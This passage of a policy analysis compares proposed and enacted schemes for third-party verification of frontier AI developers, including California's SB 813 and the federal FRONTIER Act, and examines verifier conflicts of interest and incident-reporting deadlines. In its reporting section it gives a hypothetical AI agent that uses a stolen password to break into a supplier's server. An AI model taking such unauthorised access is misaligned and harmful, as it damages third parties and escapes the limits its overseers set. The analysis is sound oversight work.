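Ball proposes a voluntary version, in which developers that submit to a licensed private body would gain protection from lawsuits over harm that users cause by misusing their models. Ball was a fellow at Fathom, an organisation that campaigns for independent verification. The offer gives developers a reason to join, but it would appeal most to those with the most dangerous products, since they have the most to fear from lawsuits. The protection would also remove one of the pressures that keep companies careful, so the trade is worthwhile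 only if the private body's checks prevent more harm than the threat of lawsuits would have.

California chose a milder approach in SB 813, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 9 September (text reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813*, 2026). The law gives a state agency until the start of 2028 to decide how it will approve verifiers, and no company has to hire one. If somebody sues over harm from an AI system, an audit that followed a recognised standard counts as evidence but doesn't settle the case. CIO Dive reports that Newsom signed a second law at the same time, creating a state register of AI auditors.

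Legislators had considered a stronger version, described in a California Legislature analysis, that would have created a new commission and had verifiers certify AI models. The final law drops both provisions. Sen. Jerry McNerney's office, in *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, still calls it the first law of its kind in the country. For now, the law mainly offers a way to recognise competent auditors, so its effect will depend on whether customers, insurers or courts start to expect an audit.

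The FRONTIER Act would make verification compulsory for the very large developers. The bill went to two House committees on 23 July (LegiScan, *US HB9925*, 2026). A new official in the Commerce Department would license the verifiers. A verifier would report to the official and the developer simultaneously, at least every six months. If the verifier found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to alert the commerce secretary within 72 hours. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, the secretary could then suspend the model's development or use, initially for up to 45 days.

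Daniel King, of the Foundation for American Innovation, praises the bill for leaving technical details out of the statute. But the bill also requires verifiers to make a non-technical judgement about whether a company's precautions ensure that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risks. One verifier might accept a small chance of a deadly epidemic in return for faster medical research, and another might not. Hadfield and Clark wanted elected governments to make these choices.

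The bill could also give industry standards legal weight, because large developers would have to explain how they incorporate "widely-accepted" industry practices. If the planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI wrote those practices, its founders would influence what verifiers expect from everyone. As a safeguard, the bill would have the Commerce Department set its own minimum requirements.

### When the developer chooses and pays

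In all four schemes the developer can choose its verifier, and three of them clearly expect it to pay or allow it to.

| Scheme | Must developers use a verifier? | What gives the scheme force |
|---|---|---|
| Hadfield and Clark | Yes | The verifier can fine developers and can lose its licence |
| Ball | No | Protection from some lawsuits |
| SB 813 | No | The audit counts as evidence in court |
| FRONTIER Act | Yes, if very large | Fines of up to $1 million a day and emergency orders |

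SB 813 lets a verifier charge the company it assesses but forbids any link between the fee and the result. The FRONTIER Act has a similar ban for auditors, who check whether a company follows its own safety plan. Its section on verifiers, who judge whether the plan is good enough, has no such ban, though the Commerce Department could add one when it writes rules on conflicts of interest.

A ban of this kind stops a company from paying extra for a pass, but the company can still hire a different verifier next year. Factories in Gujarat had the same choice when their auditors reported false readings. The market for AI verification would also be very small. If three verifiers share six developers, each has two clients on average and could lose half its income if one left. Verifiers could also sell consulting to the companies they judge, or employ people who hope to work there later.

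The FRONTIER Act has some protections against this. A verifier can lose its licence if a model it approved turns out to be inadequately protected, unless it had identified the problem and recommended a sufficient remedy. This gives verifiers a reason to be strict, but also a reason to list every conceivable fault so they can later say they gave a warning. The bill also lets the Commerce Department order an extra assessment to check an earlier result. If the department ordered these assessments at random and used a different verifier, it would reproduce one of the most useful parts of the Gujarat experiment.

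Lawsuits by victims could do little to make verifiers careful. The bill lets people sue a licensed verifier over a catastrophe only for death or serious injury, and only if they can show wilful misconduct by clear and convincing evidence. A company that lost $2 billion of property would have no claim against the verifier. Without some protection from lawsuits, a single disaster could bankrupt any verifier, and few would enter the market. But this protection leaves the loss of its licence as the main threat to a careless verifier, and officials may hesitate to revoke a licence when only two other verifiers remain.

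The simplest remedy is for the government to assign verifiers and pay them from a compulsory fee on developers. That would give up some of the competition that Hadfield and Clark want, but verifiers could still compete for assignments by finding faults that others had missed. Fathom calls for a competitive market of verifiers who answer for real-world outcomes, and competing to find faults would serve that aim better than competing for developers' business.

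### Reporting one incident by three routes

The FRONTIER Act's incident-reporting rule shows how much can depend on the route. A developer would have 72 hours to report a "critical safety incident" after learning facts sufficient for a reasonable belief that one has occurred.

Suppose a developer is testing an AI agent internally. On Tuesday the 2nd, an engineer discovers that the agent has used a stolen password to enter a supplier's server. If the developer reports to a public regulator under the bill's wording, the report is due by Friday the 5th.

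Now suppose the law lets an industry body write the instructions and collect the reports. In its guidance, the body starts the clock when a company's safety committee classifies the incident, and changes the deadline from 72 hours to three working days. The committee meets on Monday the 8th, and the body receives the report on Thursday the 11th. It sends the regulator a summary on the last day of the month.

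A verifier could also cause a delay. If it sees the agent's records on Friday the 5th and spends a week deciding whether the incident undermines its last assessment, the bill then gives it another seven days to submit an extra report.

| Route | What starts the clock | When the regulator hears |
|---|---|---|
| Directly from the developer | The engineer's discovery on the 2nd | The 5th |
| Through an industry body | The committee's decision on the 8th | The 30th |
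| Through a verifier | The verifier's decision on the 12th | The 19th |

Under the bill, the verifier would report in addition to the developer, so the slower route would do no harm. The danger would be a law that let developers report to the verifier or the industry body instead of the regulator.

The direct route has weak points too. The bill's definition of a critical incident covers theft of a model, harm from a catastrophic risk, loss of control, and some kinds of deception by a model. An agent's break-in at a supplier would normally fall far short of the bill's threshold for catastrophe, which is more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, so it would probably have to count as "loss of control", which the bill doesn't define. The developer could argue that it never lost control, because its staff switched the agent off as soon as they noticed. An industry body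 might adopt that reading for all its members, and a verifier might accept it to keep a client.

It is also unclear when the clock starts, because the bill refers to what the developer learns without specifying whether an engineer's knowledge counts as the company's. If only a senior manager's knowledge counts, a company could delay the deadline by being slow to tell its managers. The regulator could fix this by stating that the clock starts when any employee or contractor learns the facts.

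Who receives a report determines who can act on it. Under the bill, reports would go confidentially to the Commerce Department, and state attorneys general could ask to receive them. Police would have to be told within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Congress and the president would get a yearly summary without names, the first by January 2028. The supplier in the example is not on this list, although it has the most urgent need to change its passwords. Other developers may also need a warning if their agents could do the same.

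An industry body could support incident reporting without controlling the duty to report. It could write worked examples of reportable incidents, design a common form and pass technical warnings to other developers within hours. The regulator would still define what must be reported, set the deadline and receive every report directly. A verifier could then search a random sample of a developer's records for unreported incidents, and measure how long the developer took to report an incident after an employee first discovered it.
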